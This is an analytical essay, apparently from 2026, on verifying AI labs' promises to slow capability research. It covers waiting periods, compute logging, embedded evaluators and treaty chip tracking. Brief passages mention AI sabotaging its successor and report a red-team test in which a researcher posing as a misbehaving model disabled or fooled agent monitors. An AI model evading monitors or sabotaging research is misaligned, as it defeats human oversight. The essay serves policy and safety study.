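
The main problem is that the rule rewards developers for releasing models early. A developer that wanted to use a powerful hacking model for research would first have to release it to the public, which would end the defenders' head start. Public release and internal research also carry different risks. A model whose filters fail to stop criminals might be fairly safe if only a few trusted researchers use it. Sabotage is a separate risk, since even a model that refuses to help any criminal might sabotage its successor. The rule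 could still slow research a great deal, though. If Anthropic followed the rule during its present pause on releases, no new model could contribute to capability research until the filters against misuse were good enough.

### Is a short wait worth having?

Häggström considers the 14 days almost worthless. Suppose AI that nobody can control is six more generations of Claude away, and research stops completely during each wait. The rule then gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is an upper limit for those six generations, since research doesn't stop. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

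Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. In Gould and Bostock's model, the proposed 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, which falls well short even if Amodei is right about how much time safety researchers need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that Anthropic's idea of responsible practice is itself inadequate, and that it therefore does little good for other companies to copy it.

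Some critics want a much longer wait than 14 days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that developers might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They expect this to delay the point at which AI systems doing research could sabotage it and give the next model aims of their own.

Such a long wait might let China overtake the United States. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a five-month delay could use up most of it if China kept its present pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect China to slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is AI computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI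 does more of the research, that computing power can increasingly make up for lost time. The argument is weaker if export controls fail or if China pools its chips and American companies don't.

The best argument for the 14-day rule is that it provides practice. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has developed a good one. Anthropic can now work out when a model counts as trained, which projects count as capability research, and which exceptions are necessary. For example, annawang would let an auditor approve early use of a particular model to deal with an emergency. A two-week trial can reveal such problems with little disruption, before a law imposes a 60- or 90-day rule on every developer.

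Lifland also sees value in practising, and calls the delay itself "non-negligible". But other developers and legislators will learn from the trial only if Anthropic publishes what happened, including any exceptions it made and any work it found hard to classify. The trial would be most informative if a new model arrived while a competitor was ahead, because that is when waiting two weeks would hurt the company most.

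## Could outsiders check that a promised order is kept?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that the team got around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

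It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that got 1 to 2% was on schedule, and nobody could have proved before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

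The words "secured to date" also meant the promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving safety research a shrinking share.

To check a promise like this, outsiders need to know which models the developer has, how much computing power each use receives, what the work is for, and whether the developer is doing other work somewhere they can't see.

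### Which models exist?

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period starts when the company finishes training a new model, but the public may not hear of that model for months. For outsiders to check the wait, the company has to record the date training ended and let someone outside see the record.

Amodei's solution is embedded evaluators, people from an independent organisation who work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Amodei calls this the key step towards verifiable promises about the pace of AI, and compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to get such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic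 is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

Outsiders can learn more about an AI company's progress with inside access than from product launches alone. For a report published in November, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including the latest internal models raises the estimated pace of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting acceleration.

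Evaluators depend on the company's records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. There is no sign that Anthropic left a model out of its records, but METR would probably have discovered an omission only if somebody mentioned the model in an interview.

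### How much computing power does each use get?

A developer can log every job that runs on its chips. Larsen and Dean propose that each entry list the chip-hours, the type of chip, who ran the job, and the model and data used. The developer would then adjust the hours for how powerful the chips are, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals.

The adjustment matters because chips differ so much in speed. A company with 100 chips might give its safety team 20 old ones that are a third as fast as the other 80. The team would have a fifth of the chips but less than 8% of the computing power.

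An auditor can check a log of the jobs run on a site's chips for missing entries by counting the chips. If the recorded jobs and idle time don't add up to the hours the chips were available, the log is incomplete. Purchase records and electricity bills make it harder to hide chips at a known site. These checks don't reveal a job recorded under the wrong heading.

Larsen and Dean say the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would look for loopholes. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a developer that reported using 15% of its computing power for capability research might really be using 21%. By the formula Tadepalli uses, research with the same amount of labour would then run at about 61% of its pre-cap pace instead of 52%, so the cap would still produce most of the intended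 slowdown.

Anthropic accepts the principle of publishing such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power among three things that the public should be able to track, and says embedded evaluators will monitor them. METR's autumn assessment, the first attempt at an outside check, was supposed to cover how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, the figure an outsider would most need to check a promise about first uses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

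### What is the work for?

A perfect log might show that a researcher used 10,000 chip-hours on a particular model, but not why. OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments on weak-to-strong supervision in December 2023, and Anthropic later gave the problem to nine copies of Claude. A safety researcher working on this problem so that people can supervise smarter AI could, for example, run the same code on the same data as a capability researcher who wants models to be less affected by mistakes in their training data.

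Other kinds of work are just as ambiguous. When testers list the hacking tasks a model can't yet do, they measure its danger but also produce a list of skills for the next model to learn. A product team that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can fairly say it has made the model safer. If safety work is exempt from a waiting period or brings a team more chips, researchers have a good reason to emphasise the safety side of whatever they are doing, and they can do so without lying.

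Auditors could try judging the work by its results on safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that these tests generally measure more than how capable a model is. If they didn't, every capability project would count as safety work. It also found that the relationship between safety scores and capability differs from company to company. An auditor would therefore have to work out how each company's safety scores usually change as its models become more capable, and credit a project only with improvement beyond that.

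For example, if a company's honesty score usually rises by half a point for each point of capability, a project that adds four points of capability should raise honesty by two. If honesty rises by five, the other three points count as the project's contribution to safety, but the model is still four points more capable. The calculation can therefore help outsiders check a promised minimum of safety research, but it can't show that a project complied with a limit on capability research.

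Many safety projects also change no score, including valuable ones such as discovering that a model deceives its users or ruling out a promising method. Projects that make models safer but less useful are the easiest to classify, because hardly anyone would do that work to build a more capable model. For example, when copies of Claude repaired ten known failures, each repair made the models worse at following instructions. Demanding such losses as proof of good intentions would be foolish, though, because developers are most likely to adopt safety methods that don't make models less useful.

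A rule could avoid some of these judgements by looking at something other than results. Weak-to-strong supervision shows how four possible rules would work.

A reviewer could classify the experiment by its purpose. Researchers would explain what it is for, and the reviewer would decide whether to believe them. This test comes closest to what people care about, and a good reviewer could approve the experiment when it is run for safety and reject it when it is run to improve capabilities. But two honest experts might disagree, and a company could learn which explanations get approved. Larsen and Dean's definition, which ignores intentions, would probably count the experiment as capability research, whoever ran it.

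One option is for auditors to check only which model did the work. If developers had to wait nine months after a model finished training before using it in AI research, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, the same experiment would be allowed with an old model and forbidden with a new one. Auditors could settle most cases with a job log and a list of training dates, although they would still have to distinguish AI research from other internal work. But safety researchers may need the newest model most. Anthropic's 14-day rule lets them use it after internal approval, so someone still has to judge the purpose of their work.

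Under a team-based definition, everything that a named safety team does would count as safety research. An outsider could check this from budgets and staff lists, and OpenAI's pledge would have been easier to check if it had used this definition. But a company could move a capability project into its safety team without changing the project. Anthropic's recent transfers of staff to alignment and security raise the same problem, because evaluators can count the people who moved but have to look at the work to know what changed.

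The experiment would count towards a safety minimum if the company published its code and results. Lifland and colleagues propose this rule, with limited exceptions, so that auditors don't have to separate safety work from capability work. A company that used its safety budget to develop a better training method would have to share the method with its competitors. Anyone could also read what was published and object if it obviously wasn't safety research.

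Publication seems the best test of whether a company has done the minimum safety research it promised. Outsiders can check what was published without judging the company's motives, and the requirement gives the company a reason to keep its promise. But publishing an experiment that also advances capabilities would advance everyone's, and some findings about cyberattacks or pathogens are too dangerous to publish. For a ban on capability research, a rule about which models may be used is better, with as few exceptions as possible. Reviewers could then judge only the exceptions and would have far fewer projects to read.

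### Is anything hidden elsewhere?

Even an accurate log covers only the chips auditors know about. A developer could rent more through another company, or ask a partner abroad to run the forbidden experiments. Auditors can compare the developer's accounts with those of chip makers and cloud providers, but they need to know which companies to ask.

People who work on a hidden project are often a better source. Insiders told the public what had happened to OpenAI's pledge, and they took a risk by talking. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman later said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the agreements. Legal protection would make it easier for employees to report a broken promise, especially if they could go to an auditor instead of a journalist.

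Automation makes whistleblowing a weaker check. If 50 people know about a hidden project, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23%.

Records of what the AI systems did could partly replace human witnesses, if nobody can tamper with those records. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have noticed this almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to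 Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what embedded evaluators can do. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and interviewed around 15 employees. The evaluators saw figures for pretraining and later training, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

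Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

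A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to share the full report with the committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

The assessment still changed what the public knew. In August, Anthropic had said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic was less certain and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator, using Anthropic's own numbers. METR also did more than repeat the company's account. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought that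 those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority the company couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such connections would probably have to step aside. During the assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

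METR's willingness to publish disagreements with Anthropic counts against the charge that it is too close to the company. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic ended the check on computing power and METR could not insist on it. A bank, by contrast, can't end its supervisor's inspection. METR took no payment for the work, but it still relies on Anthropic to invite it back, and it admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

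A law could fix much of this by giving evaluators a right to the data and protecting them from removal. It could also let a second team examine the same evidence confidentially, which would protect trade secrets without requiring everyone to trust METR. Mowshowitz supports a quicker option, which is for Congress to subpoena the full report.

### Checking a rival state

Embedded evaluators need an invitation or a court that can enforce their rights. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's experts work inside their leading AI companies, so most proposals for international verification start with AI chips.

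*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a verification scheme that borrows from nuclear arms control. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier. Governments would tell an international organisation where their chips were and keep them in known facilities. Inspectors would check that few chips were at undeclared sites and that few declared chips lacked the required features.

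Sampling works well for declared chips. If 1% of them lacked the required features, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. But inspectors can't randomly sample undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects secret data centres to be difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead.

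*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000) outside a monitored facility. The limit is low because even a few chips can complete a large training run given enough time. At the speed implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 16 H100s would take a month to perform 10²² operations and about eight years to perform 10²⁴.

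The proposal relies on AI chips being expensive, specialised and needed by the thousands. It becomes less effective as researchers learn to build stronger models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better methods. Inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips, so they would have to depend on interviews and whistleblowers, and whistleblowers face much greater danger in a dictatorship than at OpenAI.

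This kind of treaty could stop a rival from training a very large model, but it would reveal little about how the rival was using its existing models. Inspectors would first find out whether chips were training new models or running old ones, but safety research and capability research each involve both activities. To learn whether a million AI copies were designing vaccines or a successor model, inspectors would have to read the work, including any military and commercial secrets in it. An AI inspector might one day do this without revealing the secrets, but both governments would first have to trust it.

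### Which promises are easiest to check?

The promises below run roughly from easiest to hardest to check, for an outsider who has access to one developer's records.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of certain research | The publications | Publishing late or leaving out the best results |
| Train no model above a set size | Number of chips and how long they ran | Using undeclared chips |
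| Use all chips to serve outside customers during a pause | Job logs and customer records | Selling access to a friendly company that does the research |
| Keep new models out of all AI research for a set time | Job logs and training dates | Calling a new model an upgrade of an old one |
| Keep new models out of capability research only | The same, plus the purpose of each project | Calling capability research safety research |
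| Limit capability research to a set share of computing power | A full account of all computing power, sorted by purpose | Mislabelling many small jobs |
| Put safety first throughout the company | All of the above, plus what managers would otherwise have done | Making the promise too vague to break |

At present, only the limit on training size looks practical between rival states. A pause might also be practical if inspectors could tell from the chips that training had stopped.

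Anthropic's 14-day rule is in the middle of the table. The rule would be easier to check without its exception for safety research, but that research would then lose the two weeks meant to benefit it. The company could instead keep the exception and make it easier to check by publishing a list of the projects it approved during each wait, or by showing the list to an evaluator when publication would be dangerous.

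OpenAI could have made its promise much easier to check by, for example, promising 20% of its computing power in every quarter, adjusted for chip quality, to alignment research with published results. An outside auditor with the right to report a shortfall would then have known by the end of 2023 whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.
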